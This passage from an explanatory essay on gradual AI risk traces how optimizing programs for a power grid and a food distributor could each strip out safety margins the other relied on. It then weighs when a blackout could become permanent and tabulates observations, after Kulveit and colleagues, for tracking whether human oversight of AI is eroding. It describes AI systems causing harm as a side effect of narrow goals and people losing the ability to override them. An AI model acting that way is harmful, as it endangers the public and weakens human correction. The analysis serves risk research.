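Other programs might be cutting safety margins too. A food distributor's program could reduce its stocks from ten days' supply to three because no blackout has lasted longer than two days. That was reasonable while the grid had a large reserve, but the grid's program and the distributor's have now each removed a margin that made the other's savings safe.

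A blackout would become a world-scale catastrophe only under several further conditions. Many grids would have to fail at once, because neighboring regions can usually help. Grids that used the same program might all have thin reserves, but they would still need a common trigger, since a storm hits only one region. The blackout would then have to last, perhaps because it destroyed equipment that takes years to replace, and the survivors would have to be unable to rebuild. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, they fail to rebuild because distrust, poverty and conflict had already weakened society. A grid program could plausibly cause enormous harm by itself, but nobody has shown how it could make that harm permanent in a world otherwise able to recover.

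### Observations that could change minds

People could observe whether the ability to correct harms is growing or shrinking, even though nobody can observe in advance whether a harm will be permanent. Kulveit and colleagues propose several useful measures, including the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and the amount of money these systems spend without supervision.

| Disagreement | What should reassure a worried person | What should worry a skeptic |
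|---|---|---|
| Do people correct profitable harms? | Harms stay low for years after public attention moves on | Harms return, and each correction takes longer than the last |
| Do people keep their influence as AI spreads? | Officials and managers often overrule AI systems, and their decisions stick | AI systems make most major decisions, and reversing one becomes too expensive |
| Do optimizers cancel out? | Doubling the number of programs raises their total effect by only about 40% | Doubling the number of programs doubles their total effect |
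| Do narrow systems make one another's harms worse? | Changing two programs together helps no more than the sum of changing each separately | Changing them together helps much more |
| Do governments neglect people they don't need? | Governments that live mainly on taxes from AI companies keep extending voters' rights | Those governments weaken elections and cut public services |
| Do crises wear down the ability to respond? | Countries recover faster from each new crisis | Recovery takes longer each time, even when the crises are no larger |
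| Will ordinary safeguards protect vital services? | Operators keep their reserves and can restore service by hand in surprise drills | Reserves shrink year after year, and drills fail without the AI system |

The 40% figure comes from the square root of two, about 1.4. Recovery times may be the easiest of these to study now, since blackouts, cyberattacks and market crashes happen often enough to compare.
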